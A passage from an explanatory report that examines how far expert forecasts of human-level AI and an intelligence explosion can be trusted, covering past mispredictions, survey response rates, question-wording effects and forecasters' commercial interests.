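People have predicted human-level AI too early many times. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine before 2000, and Yudkowsky once forecast a singularity by 2021. Müller and Bostrom, citing an analysis by Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and a colleague, warn that predictions about AI are often inaccurate and tend to place its arrival about 25 years away, whatever year they are made. BreezyScroll's *AI researchers suggest a 5% probability of human extinction* reports a similar warning from the philosopher Émile Torres, who cited a 2012 study in which experts' long-term predictions about AI were no more accurate than the public's.

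But experts were not always so hopeful. In a poll of 67 computer scientists that Donald Michie published in 1973, 17 per cent expected machines with adult human intelligence in twenty years, and a larger share expected them to take fifty years or longer. At a 2006 conference marking the fiftieth anniversary of AI research, 41 per cent of 123 participants said simulating every aspect of human intelligence would take more than fifty years, and another 41 per cent said it would never happen.

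In the AI Impacts surveys, the expected year for human-level AI moved from 2061 to 2042 between 2016 and 2024. That doesn't fit the pattern of a date that is always 25 years away, because a date that stayed the same distance away would have moved to 2069. But *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) compared forecasts from 2016 and 2019 and found that the date for human-level AI had moved later, from 2062 to 2076. Over the same three years, the date for an AI-written *New York Times* bestseller moved earlier, from 2059 to 2034.

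Cautious forecasts have failed too. In 2023 Grace's respondents expected AI to take 22 years to have an even chance of proving theorems worthy of the best mathematics journals, and 27 years to have the same chance of solving long-standing unsolved problems. Less than three years later, according to Axios, OpenAI said that its model Astra had solved or substantially advanced ten long-standing problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. That is the company's own claim, but if even a few of the proofs hold up, the respondents were wrong by around two decades.

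The respondents had also named jobs they expected to be among the last automated, most often in computing and mathematics. AI companies have since handed most of their programming to AI. The respondents may have assumed that people would have to keep building AI until it could do every other job, and overlooked the possibility that it would take over that work first.

Other cautious forecasts still look reasonable. The same respondents expected that AI would not be able to research and write a high-quality machine learning paper for 19 years, and experts rejected both papers that Kirgis and colleagues' AI agents wrote in 2026.

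Recent predictions give little basis for deciding whom to trust. Epoch AI compared forecasts of AI progress in 2025 from people who expected human-level AI by 2030 with those from people who expected it later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference was too small to be meaningful. Good short-term forecasts also don't settle the dispute over an intelligence explosion, because people can agree about next year's test scores and still disagree about whether such scores lead to one.

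### How much the opinions count as evidence

Most of the people invited to these surveys didn't answer. The response rate was 31 per cent for Müller and Bostrom, 15 per cent for AI Impacts in 2023 and 10 per cent in 2024. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a famous critic of AI, refused to answer Müller and Bostrom's questions because he considered the questions biased and a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom then pressed 28 other people who hadn't replied, but only three answered, too few to show whether Dreyfus was typical.

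A reader made the same objection in the comments on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), suggesting that researchers who aren't worried about AI may never have opened the survey. The effect's size is unknown but could be large. In 2023, 29 per cent of those who answered gave the explosion argument a probability above 60 per cent. If only 15 per cent of those who didn't respond would have put it that high, the share among all the researchers invited would be about 17 per cent.

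In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the journal version of the 2023 study, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues checked for such bias and found that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates. This is reassuring about the characteristics that the organisers could look up, but those didn't include non-respondents' views on an explosion. Portfolio notes that the 2024 sample probably contains too few people from the leading AI companies, because these companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds its names. Field's interviews suggest that this would make the results too sceptical.

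The wording of questions has an even clearer effect. In 2023, AI Impacts asked some participants in which year human-level AI would have a 50 per cent chance of existing, and others how likely it was by certain years. The first group's answers implied that the 50 per cent point was 17 years away, and the second group's implied 34. When the question was about automating every occupation instead of every task, the date moved from 2047 to 2116, although a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. Answers about extinction are more stable. Four differently worded questions produced medians of 5 or 10 per cent, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

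Commercial interest is harder to judge. Clark works for Anthropic, and another of Chan's co-authors, Jakub Pachocki, works for OpenAI. Both companies benefit if investors believe that AI will soon improve itself, but talk of extinction may bring regulation they would rather avoid. Academics have interests too, and one of Field's participants thought that universities avoided the subject for fear of losing funding. Company researchers see unreleased models and internal results, so ignoring them would exclude some of the best-informed people.

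Whether others can check a forecaster's reasons is a more useful question. Clark based his 60 per cent estimate mainly on public test results and explained how he interpreted them, so a sceptic can accept the results but dispute his view that AI research needs few original ideas. Altman gave no such argument with his remark about the singularity.
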